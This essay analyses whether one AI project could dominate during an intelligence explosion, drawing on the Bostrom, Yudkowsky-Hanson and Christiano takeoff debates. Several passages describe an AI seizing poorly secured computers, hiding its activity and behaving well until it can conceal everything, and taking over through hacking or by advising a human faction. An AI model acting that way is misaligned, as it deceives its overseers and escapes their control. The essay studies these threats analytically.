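# Winner-take-all dynamics in an intelligence explosion: rival AI projects, races and the case for cooperation

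## The feedback loop, the lead and what winning would mean

In AI development, winner-take-all dynamics could turn one developer's small advantage into dominance over all the others. Several companies are building AI systems that may soon be able to build better AI systems. The first company to succeed might come to dominate, or its rivals might stay close enough behind to prevent that.

The markets for search engines and operating systems each came to have one big winner, largely because each new user made the product more useful to the next. The worry is that AI could also produce one big winner, but for a different reason. A good enough AI system, unlike a search engine, might design its successor, and its owner would then have both a better product and a faster way of making the one after.

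Writers on the subject usually call the competitors "projects", meaning any organised effort to build the most capable AI, whether a company, a government programme or an alliance. Predicting which project will win does not identify who would make the decisions afterwards. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, plans to sell shares to the public on terms that leave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

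### How the loop works

To improve an AI model, researchers think of a change to the method, write the code, try it in a small experiment and read the results. The changes that work go into a large and expensive training run, which produces a new model. Once an AI system can do some of these tasks, the same researchers get through more experiments in a month. More experiments lead to better methods, which produce a better model. That model can do tasks the last one could not, so the AI's share of the work rises and the next improvement comes sooner.

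This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase only for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, uses it more broadly for a process in which AI takes over a growing share of the work of developing AI. The broad sense is more useful for asking who gets ahead, because a project could gain a great deal from the loop long before it runs without humans. An intelligence explosion is a period in which the loop is strong enough that progress keeps accelerating.

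Some arithmetic shows why people expect the change to be abrupt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of the world's research effort at under 5 per cent a year. It also says that the cost of running an AI model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grows about two and a half times. Together, these trends could make the "population" of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. While AI contributes almost nothing to research, even 25-fold growth adds little. But if AI effort reaches one per cent of the human total, at that rate it will be a quarter of the human total a year later and more than six times the human total a year after that.

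The calculation extrapolates trends from early 2025, and progress may not keep pace with research effort. Ideas may get harder to find, and experiments need computing power and time however many researchers are waiting for the results. This is why *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects a smaller speed-up in fields such as particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or costly. The calculation also covers all the world's AI combined, so even if it is entirely right, the benefit could go to one project or to ten.

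Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic and OpenAI both say they intend to close the loop by automating AI research. By November 2026 they had gone part of the way. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A week later OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement on the company's own risk scale, in a passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

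Both companies were evaluating their own work. The closest thing to an outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR's main findings were that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The philosopher Toby Ord reads the published scores as showing a speed-up closer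 to 1.4 times.

### What a lead is

Those figures compare Anthropic with its own past, so they don't measure its lead over rivals. A project can double its speed without gaining a lead if its rivals do the same. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic may simply have been catching up.

One project's lead over another can be measured in time, as the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now, or as the ratio of their capabilities. Treating the two measures as interchangeable, as people do in conversation, does no harm while progress is steady, but in an intelligence explosion one can grow while the other stays the same.

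Suppose project A is twice as capable as project B on some agreed scale, and both double in capability every year. A's lead is then twelve months, or two to one. Now A's AI becomes good enough to speed up A's research, and A starts doubling every six months. After a year A has quadrupled and B has doubled, so A is four times as capable as B. But A's lead in time is still twelve months, because B has just reached the level A had a year earlier. If that level of AI gives B the same boost, B will follow A's path from then on, a year behind.

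So is A running away? In months, no. But what a year's delay costs depends on how much happens in a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a rival twelve months behind lacks ten years of technology by today's reckoning. Two people can look at the same gap, one calling it small because it is a year and the other calling it enormous because it is a decade's worth of inventions, and both can be right about the numbers. (The ratio also needs a scale on which "twice as capable" means something. Test scores seldom provide one, so published ratios deserve some suspicion.)

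Takeoff is the transition from AI that can automate AI research to AI that far surpasses human experts. Its length determines how much time followers have to respond. If takeoff lasts five years, a project one year behind can get through most of it before the leader finishes. If it lasts three months, the leader finishes before that project begins.

Diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances to everyone else, shortens a lead. Companies publish their work, competitors imitate what they can see, researchers take what they know to new employers, customers buy access, and spies steal. The leading projects clearly think diffusion matters, since they spend effort on stopping it, though that effort isn't evidence of how well they will succeed. Anthropic described its cuts to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI, in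 the material on GPT-6.2 that Mowshowitz quotes, reports stronger protections against unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

### Four things people call winning

The mildest sense of winning is commercial leadership, which means having the most revenue, the most customers or the highest valuation. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and the top of its planned share price range would value it at about $1.02 trillion, Observer reports. It also made a small operating loss in its latest quarter and has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with payments due as late as 2045. A company can sell a great deal of AI and still be very vulnerable to a competitor with a better or cheaper product.

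The public may not know which developer has the most capable AI. According to Rodriguez, the scores that METR examined included those of three internal Anthropic models stronger than any publicly released model. A developer may hold back its best model because it is dangerous, or because it is more valuable for research than as a product. The feedback loop depends on the models a developer uses internally, whether or not it releases them.

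Commercial success and a lead in AI research are only loosely linked. People understandably confuse them, because sales and share offerings pay for computing power, computing power trains better models, and better models sell. But a project with a government behind it may need no customers, and a company with many customers may use its computing power to serve them rather than to do research.

Economic dominance goes much further than that. It means controlling so much of the world's production that everyone else has to deal with the winner on the winner's terms. Anthropic's nine months of revenue, annualized, come to about $44 billion, less than 0.05% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion. To reach dominance, a project would need AI that could do most kinds of work, and it would also need to keep the proceeds. Where two or three suppliers offer something similar, competition pushes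 prices down and most of the gain goes to customers.

The last sense of winning is power over all rivals, including states, which means being able to make them comply or to stop them from ever catching up. Wealth alone does not give a project this power. A very rich company is still subject to the government of the country where its data centres are, and a state with nuclear weapons can refuse a very rich neighbour's demands. A project might also have this power while its share of the world economy was still modest, if its AI could disable other countries' defences.

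Arguments about winner-take-all AI often use evidence about one kind of winning to support a conclusion about another. For example, a concentrated market is a reason to expect a few large AI companies, but it is much weaker evidence that one of them will govern the world. Anyone who draws that further conclusion has to explain how the first outcome would lead to the second.

### One winner, one ruler

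The strongest kind of winning is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. A project might have such an advantage and not use it, either because it chose not to or because it didn't notice the advantage in time.

Bostrom's companion term, "singleton", means a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. A dictatorship would qualify, but so would a world government with elections, or a treaty body whose members had agreed to be bound by it on the largest questions. Forecasting one winner is therefore different from forecasting one ruler. One project could win outright and then hand its power to an institution that its former rivals help to run. Or no project might ever pull ahead, and the rivals, tired of the danger, could form a singleton by setting up a common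 authority.

The decision-maker might also not be human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists two kinds of takeover among the period's dangers, one by AI that its makers failed to align with human interests and one by the people who control superintelligent AI. In the first case, a project could win the race for capability without gaining any power.

### Choosing before the result is known

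Projects have to act long before anyone knows which of these outcomes is coming, and each one's best course depends on what the others do. Game theory studies such choices, and people on both sides of the dispute use three of its terms. Here the choice is between racing (developing as fast as possible) and pacing (holding development to a speed that safety work can match).

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. It need not be good for any of them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each project does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paced. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each project would rather pace as long as the other does too, and races only for fear of being left behind. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are then both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends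 on what they believe about one another.

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, pointed out that rival companies and several governments would have to accept the same limits at the same time, with no treaty obliging them to. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told him that this was impossible, and that Elon Musk for one would never slow down. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Musk's company SpaceXAI supported him, as did OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed.

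If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, such declarations matter very little, because each signatory gains by racing whether or not the others keep their word. If it is an assurance game, they could matter a good deal, provided that the projects can check on one another. The public record so far is consistent with either game. In the weeks when Amodei made his appeal, METR was still analyzing Anthropic's data and finding a pace about twice that of a year earlier.

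The dispute covers three questions. Will one project pull ahead, or will diffusion keep the others close behind? If one does pull ahead, what would it do with its lead, and how much could it do? And how should projects act now, while none knows whether it will lead?

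## The view that one project will win

The belief that one project will pull permanently ahead rests on an argument that three writers developed over half a century. The statistician I. J. Good began it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

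In that passage, Good describes machines surpassing people, but he doesn't claim that one machine would surpass the others. If five laboratories built ultraintelligent machines in the same month, everything he wrote there could come true without any of them winning. To show that one project would win, someone also has to show that the improvements would come quickly and would stay with whoever made them.

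### Why the gains might stay in one place

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show both in 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson that makes up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a very fast intelligence explosion.)

Yudkowsky imagined an AI improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then gets ten thousand times as much computing power, by renting it or by taking over poorly secured computers on the internet. Even if this made the AI only ten times faster at improving itself, he argued, the changes would take five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement would also run on ten thousand times as much hardware, making it more likely to lead to further improvements. He compared this to a pile of uranium. Adding more uranium doesn't change how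 an atom splits, but above a certain size each split sets off more than one other, so the reaction keeps accelerating.

Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution took around five million years to make our ancestors' brains five times larger, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He expected the biggest jump to come when an AI could do AI research as well as human researchers.

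Yudkowsky argued that the gains would stay local because people build AI programs so differently. An AI can change its own code far more easily than it can sell the change to "a friend who happens to be written on different source code". In 2008 the projects aiming at general AI had such different designs that he could hardly imagine two of them trading what they had learned. AIs clever enough to trade despite these differences would already be clever enough to do AI research, so by then the explosion should have started somewhere. Whichever system began first would keep its improvements and any further improvements they made possible. Hanson, by contrast, expected AIs to trade their improvements and advance together.

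Yudkowsky made this argument on the assumption that the field would stay as fragmented as it was then. In one important respect it has become less fragmented, because distillation lets a developer copy some of a rival's abilities without seeing any of the rival's code. OpenAI is strengthening its protections against distillation, which it would not be doing if incompatible code were enough protection.

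He also named two outcomes that would count against his view. If programmers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability, with the AI doing little to improve itself, that would weaken his view "to some degree". If they pushed one past the level of a very smart human and it kept improving smoothly, with no explosion, his analysis would be wrong. The first outcome looks fairly close to how AI reached its present state. Human researchers drove most of the progress, and METR's findings suggest that the most important stages of training still depended on them in late 2026. It is not yet known whether the second will happen.

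In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that nobody could calculate the course of such an explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) named the key quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much further a mind improves when it puts its computing power and better methods into improving itself. He proposed that each side draw its expected returns as a curve, so that people could check it against the history of brains, chess programs and so on. This turned a clash of intuitions into a research question, which he left open.

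Even very high returns to self-improvement would determine only how fast an intelligence explosion happens, not whether one project wins. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* accepts that self-improvement gives a project a compounding advantage over its rivals, but denies that rapid self-improvement is enough to produce a single dominant agent. If every project could use the leader's discoveries a week later, all of them would go through the intelligence explosion together.

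### The lead against the length of the takeoff

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compares the leader's head start over its rivals with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none ever far enough ahead to overpower the rest. If its length is somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

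To see how long head starts usually are, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. These are his rough figures for how far the second country was behind:

| Technology | First | Gap to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
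| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years between rival projects are typical. These are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, which is why he thinks the speed of the takeoff matters so much.

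Six contests between the same two countries are a small sample. Three of the gaps were four months or less and three were at least three years, so the average describes none of them. The contests also all required factories, launch sites or test ranges. Bostrom suggests that mathematical discoveries may be closer to AI, and gives the example of public-key cryptography, the method that lets strangers exchange secret messages. British government cryptographers knew two of its most important ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978.

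None of this weakens the conclusion about a takeoff of days, because every gap in the table is longer than that. But if takeoff lasts a year or two, the outcome depends heavily on whether the leader is one month or sixty months ahead.

Bostrom's reasons for taking a fast takeoff seriously come from the chapter before. He writes the rate at which an AI improves as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

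Optimization power is how much skilled effort goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, nearly all the effort comes from the project's staff and the outside world. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI starts to supply more effort than everyone else combined. After that, each gain in the AI's ability also increases the effort behind the next gain.

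Bostrom illustrates this with a system that doubles in capability every 18 months before the crossover. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and by the same formula the next two take about 4.7 and 2.7 months. The system becomes a thousand times as capable in a little under 18 months from the crossover. The example assumes that the system gets easier to improve as it gets better. If recalcitrance stays constant instead, and the AI supplies all the effort, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Bostrom offers both as illustrations and says nobody yet knows the real shape of the curve.

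A takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up can produce one winner even when two projects go through it at the same time. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap widens once the one in front passes the top and starts downhill. Suppose a takeoff takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader is six months ahead. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower, which started in month 6, does not reach the crossover until month 15. For three months the leader has a superintelligence while its nearest rival still depends mostly on human effort, and Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

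The weak point is the crossover. Bostrom argues that a promising project would attract more staff, money and computing power. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, objects that projects attract more resources all the time without coming to rival the rest of the world in useful research. The argument needs estimates of how much the effort will grow and where the crossover lies, and Bostrom gives neither. In a comment on the group's next post, *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) added that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving at a similar rate. On that view, the leader's rivals would also be improving during the first nine months of Bostrom's example.

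### What a four-month lead is worth

The cyclists' gap can be put into numbers. Suppose the follower goes through the same stages as the leader, a fixed number of months later. The follower's capability today is then what the leader's was that many months ago, and since then the leader has doubled once for every doubling time that fits into the gap:

capability ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

The same four-month lead gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. The leader is 1.26 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every twelve months, twice as capable if it doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month, since the lead then contains four doublings.

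The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows exponentially with the lead, so small changes in the lead matter more as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every twelve months, cutting the lead from four months to two reduces the ratio from 1.26 to 1.12, which hardly anyone would notice. If it doubles every month, the same cut reduces the ratio from 16 to 4. A leaked method or stolen model that saves the follower two months therefore narrows the capability gap far more during an explosion than before it.

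For a fixed lead, a short doubling time makes the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's large, but the ratio keeps growing only while the doubling time keeps shrinking. In Bostrom's accelerating example, a project with a four-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower when the follower reaches the crossover, and about 3.2 times as capable a year later. In his example with constant recalcitrance, the ratio stays constant as long as the lead does. Anyone who expects the gap to widen without limit is therefore assuming that AI will keep getting easier to improve, or that the leader will lengthen its lead.

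The formula gives only a ratio of capability, and what a project gains from that advantage depends on how it uses it. An army with 16 times the firepower of its enemy usually wins, but a company with a product 16 times better may still have to obey a court.

### Whether the winner would use its advantage

Bostrom treats this as a separate question, and his main historical case is the American nuclear monopoly. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and he thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one. It could have threatened to destroy any other country's nuclear programme, and some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted it to. Instead, in 1946, the American government proposed the Baruch plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international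 agency and ended the monopoly. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted, and the arms race followed.

People with such an advantage might hold back because they usually value a second fortune less than the first. A state, for example, will not stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of expanding it tenfold, even though the bet breaks even on average. People also follow rules that forbid some actions whatever the gain, and they fear that an irreversible, unprecedented step will go wrong.

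Conspirators also have to worry about each other. Suppose that sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could later do the same. Since anyone might eventually be shut out, all hundred have some reason to leave the existing order alone. Another deterrent is the cost of conquest, which Bostrom calls "almost unthinkably large" for an attempt to take over the world by nuclear war, even during the US nuclear monopoly.

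Bostrom thinks these restraints might not hold back an AI. An AI could have goals for which twice the resources are always twice as good, it need not follow rules that get in the way of those goals, and it might see more clearly whether its plan would work. If it is a single agent, it has no fellow conspirators to fear. But most of this describes what an AI could be like, and an AI with modest goals or firm prohibitions is equally possible in principle. Bostrom needs a further argument, about how AIs come by their goals, to show that the dangerous kind is likely.

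His point about cost is stronger, because it applies to human winners too. With a large enough technological lead, a country might disarm all the others at the press of a button, without killing anyone. It might not even need to use force if it could persuade most of the world's people to support unification. America's restraint in the 1940s is therefore weak evidence of how a winner with that kind of lead would act, since much of what held America back would no longer apply.

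It may be weak evidence for another reason. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, one commenter doubted that the United States could have won. The commenter argued that losing a few cities was unlikely to cripple the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans in 1941 and 1942. If so, the Americans never had a decisive advantage that they could have chosen not to use.

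### What has to be true

A project's head start in AI would end in world domination only if the lead lasted, rivals couldn't copy the project, nobody stopped it by force or by law, and it could turn its capability into power.

The arithmetic holds only if the lead lasts. Bostrom gives reasons why it might grow, chiefly the crossover, but he also notes that it might shrink because seeing an invention work encourages others to build their own. A leader can also deliberately give up some of its lead. If a project four months ahead stops for three months to check that its new model is safe, it is one month ahead when it starts again. With a doubling time of one month, its advantage has fallen from 16 times to 2 times.

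Bostrom argues at more length that copying could fail. He concedes that imitation normally helps those behind, but says a project could fall too far back to benefit, like a racing cyclist who drops so far behind the other riders that they no longer shield him from the wind. A laggard may not understand the leader's latest methods, or may lack the systems they run on. A leader whose research staff are AIs would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. This last argument is good for gossip and poaching but weaker for theft, because an AI is a set of files. Someone who steals those files and has enough computing power to run them gets the whole research team at once, which is impossible with a human team.

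Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they believe is close to a takeoff, and says that a powerful state might destroy a foreign project it could not acquire. In his account, one project can still win because nobody notices it in time. In 2014 intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for such projects, and he thought they were most likely to miss one completely if the breakthrough came before the subject was prominent. That explanation no longer holds, since by September 2026 the subject was prominent enough that the American president was publicly disagreeing with the heads of AI companies about whether to slow down. A government that nationalised the leading company might win in its place, but a rival state could prevent any single winner by attacking the leader's data centres.

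The last premise gets the least support. Bostrom lists skills that would bring power, such as hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons research, and sketches how a superintelligence might use them to take over. He doesn't estimate how large an advantage the superintelligence would need. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* sensibly separates the claim that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage from any claim about how fast AI will improve.

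An AI project might become far more capable without becoming powerful enough to win. The reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this too demanding, because a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can overpower the armies that matter. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest fraction of the world's output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought governments would be more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than to let it start stealing theirs. Projects are much bigger now, so they would need to grow less. Anthropic's revenue runs at about $44 billion a year, and a firm of that size would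 need to grow about 230-fold to reach $10 trillion, which is 10,000 times the budget in the estimate.

The group's favourite precedent for a small force beating a far larger one was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, which began with a few hundred men. Sceptics pointed out that the Spaniards had help from many local allies and from diseases they carried by accident. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge.

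Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast improvement would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such fast improvement, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

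## The view that many projects will stay in contention

Christiano's scepticism belongs to a line of argument that Hanson began in 2008. Both expect AI to change the world enormously, but with several projects sharing in the change at about the same time. Hanson argues from the history of innovation, while Christiano asks what would already exist, and who would own it, just before anyone built a system that could dominate.

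### Thousands of small insights

Hanson opened his exchange with Yudkowsky by describing an imaginary company, UberTool. It finds a set of tools that are unusually good for improving one another and keeps the improvements to itself. It keeps improving the tools this way until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

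The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's research team. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that it would have helped much even if Engelbart could have seen a modern computer. He argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

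On this view, a project that shuts out outsiders to protect its secrets also loses most of what would improve its product. The obvious objection is that Engelbart's tools only helped people to think, whereas a project with a million AI researchers might be able to supply its own community.

Hanson also wrote that the gap between the best competitor and the rest grows when a design's quality depends on a few crucial choices (he calls such designs "lumpy") and when one win brings resources for the next. It shrinks when competitors need inputs from each other, share standards and can see what the others are doing. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the winners in farming and industry were much less far ahead of the rest. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking far more easily by then, and thought it a good sign for the future.

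Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list and added several, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and advantages built up from earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about how much each factor would count.

*How lumpy AI services?* (Hanson, 2019) recalls Marx and Engels's forecast that one firm would dominate each industry, and that those firms would merge into a few giants that ran everything. The economy still has a great many firms, and Hanson expects AI to have many separate parts and suppliers too. The comparison is a useful warning that a story about compounding advantage can be persuasive and wrong. It is weaker as evidence about AI, because AI systems might design better AI systems, whereas nineteenth-century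 machinery could not improve its own design.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to Hanson's method of extrapolating from past economic eras. Taking an outside view helps people correct a known bias, such as underestimating how long a project will take, but it doesn't follow that the next era has to resemble earlier ones. Hanson's sample is also small, with two transitions in which the gains spread and at least one, the origin of life, in which they did not.

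In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson also reasoned that if progress is not lumpy and nobody knows how much remains to be done, there is good reason to doubt that human-level AI is only five years away. He could still be right about sharing if he is wrong about timing, since thousands of small insights might arrive quickly and reach everyone. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests that this makes his position less relevant than it was in 2008, and treats Christiano as Hanson's successor.

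### Someone else has a slightly worse one

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. The weaker AI would already produce growth almost as fast, and military capabilities almost as great, as the stronger one. When the stronger system arrived, its owner would face rivals who had been using something similar for some time.

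Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The name is misleading, because doubling in four years means growing at about 19 per cent a year, roughly five times the recent rate.

Christiano argues from economics that the weaker system should already exist. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime. It would be strange if nobody had done so. A rival that spent less, but sooner, would also gain a large military advantage and could use it to seize the latecomer's project. Christiano later applied this reasoning to the intelligence explosion itself, arguing that if one system could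 go through an explosion in a day, an earlier system could have done so in a month and would therefore have gone first.

Gradual progress alone would not keep rivals in contention, because one project could build both the strongest system and the slightly weaker one. Christiano replies that AI will be so obviously valuable that many well-funded organisations will work on it, and that a single project can't easily pull ahead of an industry that has spent trillions on research.

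Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* plausibly suggests that runners-up with nearly equal AI could resist the leader somewhat effectively and would soon reach the leader's present level, although the leader would have advanced further by then. The page's author guesses that even Christiano would expect a sudden single winner if someone introduced a self-improving AI into a world that had nothing like it. The page also describes a mixed case, in which progress is gradual until AI crosses some threshold of general ability and then jumps. In that case, years of close competition would do little to keep one project from pulling far ahead after the jump.

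### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky went through the essay in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano about it. He accepted that any dangerous AI would have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology would have even 10 per cent of the effect. He argued that no earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and that chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery of humans but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also returned to his example of a uranium pile, where the reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 but grows at 1.001.

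If self-improvement has a threshold like that, the slightly worse AI might precede the better one by only a month, or an hour. The worse AI also might not give any warning. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have reason to behave well until it could hide everything.

He also thought Christiano was assuming that everyone would know where to invest. Important inventions often come from a neglected part of a large field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, came from a small team at DeepMind while other companies were spending billions on other kinds of software. Similarly, one project might spend a billion dollars on the right approach to AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million.

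Christiano replied that a field can jump like that when it passes from lone programmers to a large laboratory, but can't do so again once spending is enormous. He had already answered the point about chimpanzees in the essay, arguing that evolution was not trying to make them useful, whereas AI developers try to make every version as useful as they can, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that large jumps in technology appear to be rare, and examines the human case as a possible reason to expect one anyway. This one exception may not outweigh the general pattern, but it is the only known case of general intelligence appearing.

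Christiano said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if investment went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely if developers refused to use AI in their own research and then one day changed their minds.

A large industry can also have a durable leader. Yudkowsky asked how Nvidia sustained a markup that Christiano estimated at tenfold. Christiano answered that the market had been too small for rivals to care much. He expected the lead to fade, although he had already lost a similar bet over the previous year.

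For the near future, Christiano predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming a great deal before anything more dramatic happened. That describes the years since rather well. Work on automating AI research has also taken place in the best-funded part of the industry, at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. All this favours Christiano's account of the lead-up. It barely tests Yudkowsky's threshold, because METR found that AI still could not make the most important contributions to training on its own. When Christiano asked for something that would support Yudkowsky's view well before the end, Yudkowsky had almost nothing to offer, so his view is hard to test in time.

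### How a slow takeoff could still have a winner

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project might win even if Christiano was right about the takeoff. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

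Kokotajlo began with war, guessing that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 Elo points above the entire world of 1910. In chess, a player with that advantage wins about nine times in ten. Ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have taken over the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and sinking a fleet is easier than governing the country it came from, but his guesses make it believable that a 30-year lead would have been enough for a takeover.

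Thirty years of progress takes three years at 10 times the speed and a little under four months at 100 times the speed. Leads of that size are common in technology today, so Kokotajlo needed only to show that a project could keep one.

In his model, each project either publishes or hoards each discovery it makes, so it can use all the public ideas plus those it has hoarded. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 100, and each of twenty followers has hoarded 10. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and each follower only 1,010, so the leader is ahead even though the followers together have hoarded 200 ideas, twice as many as the leader.

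England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought an AI project would leak less than a whole economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. He expected research to speed up enormously but leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people and institutions would be much the same. He noted that the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb even though it had spies inside the Manhattan Project. He also thought a project could survive without selling its secrets, as DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

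In Kokotajlo's example, the leading companies stop publishing. The leader starts a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. His original multipliers give 5 to 50 years, and the lead would reach the 30-year mark only if progress was at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

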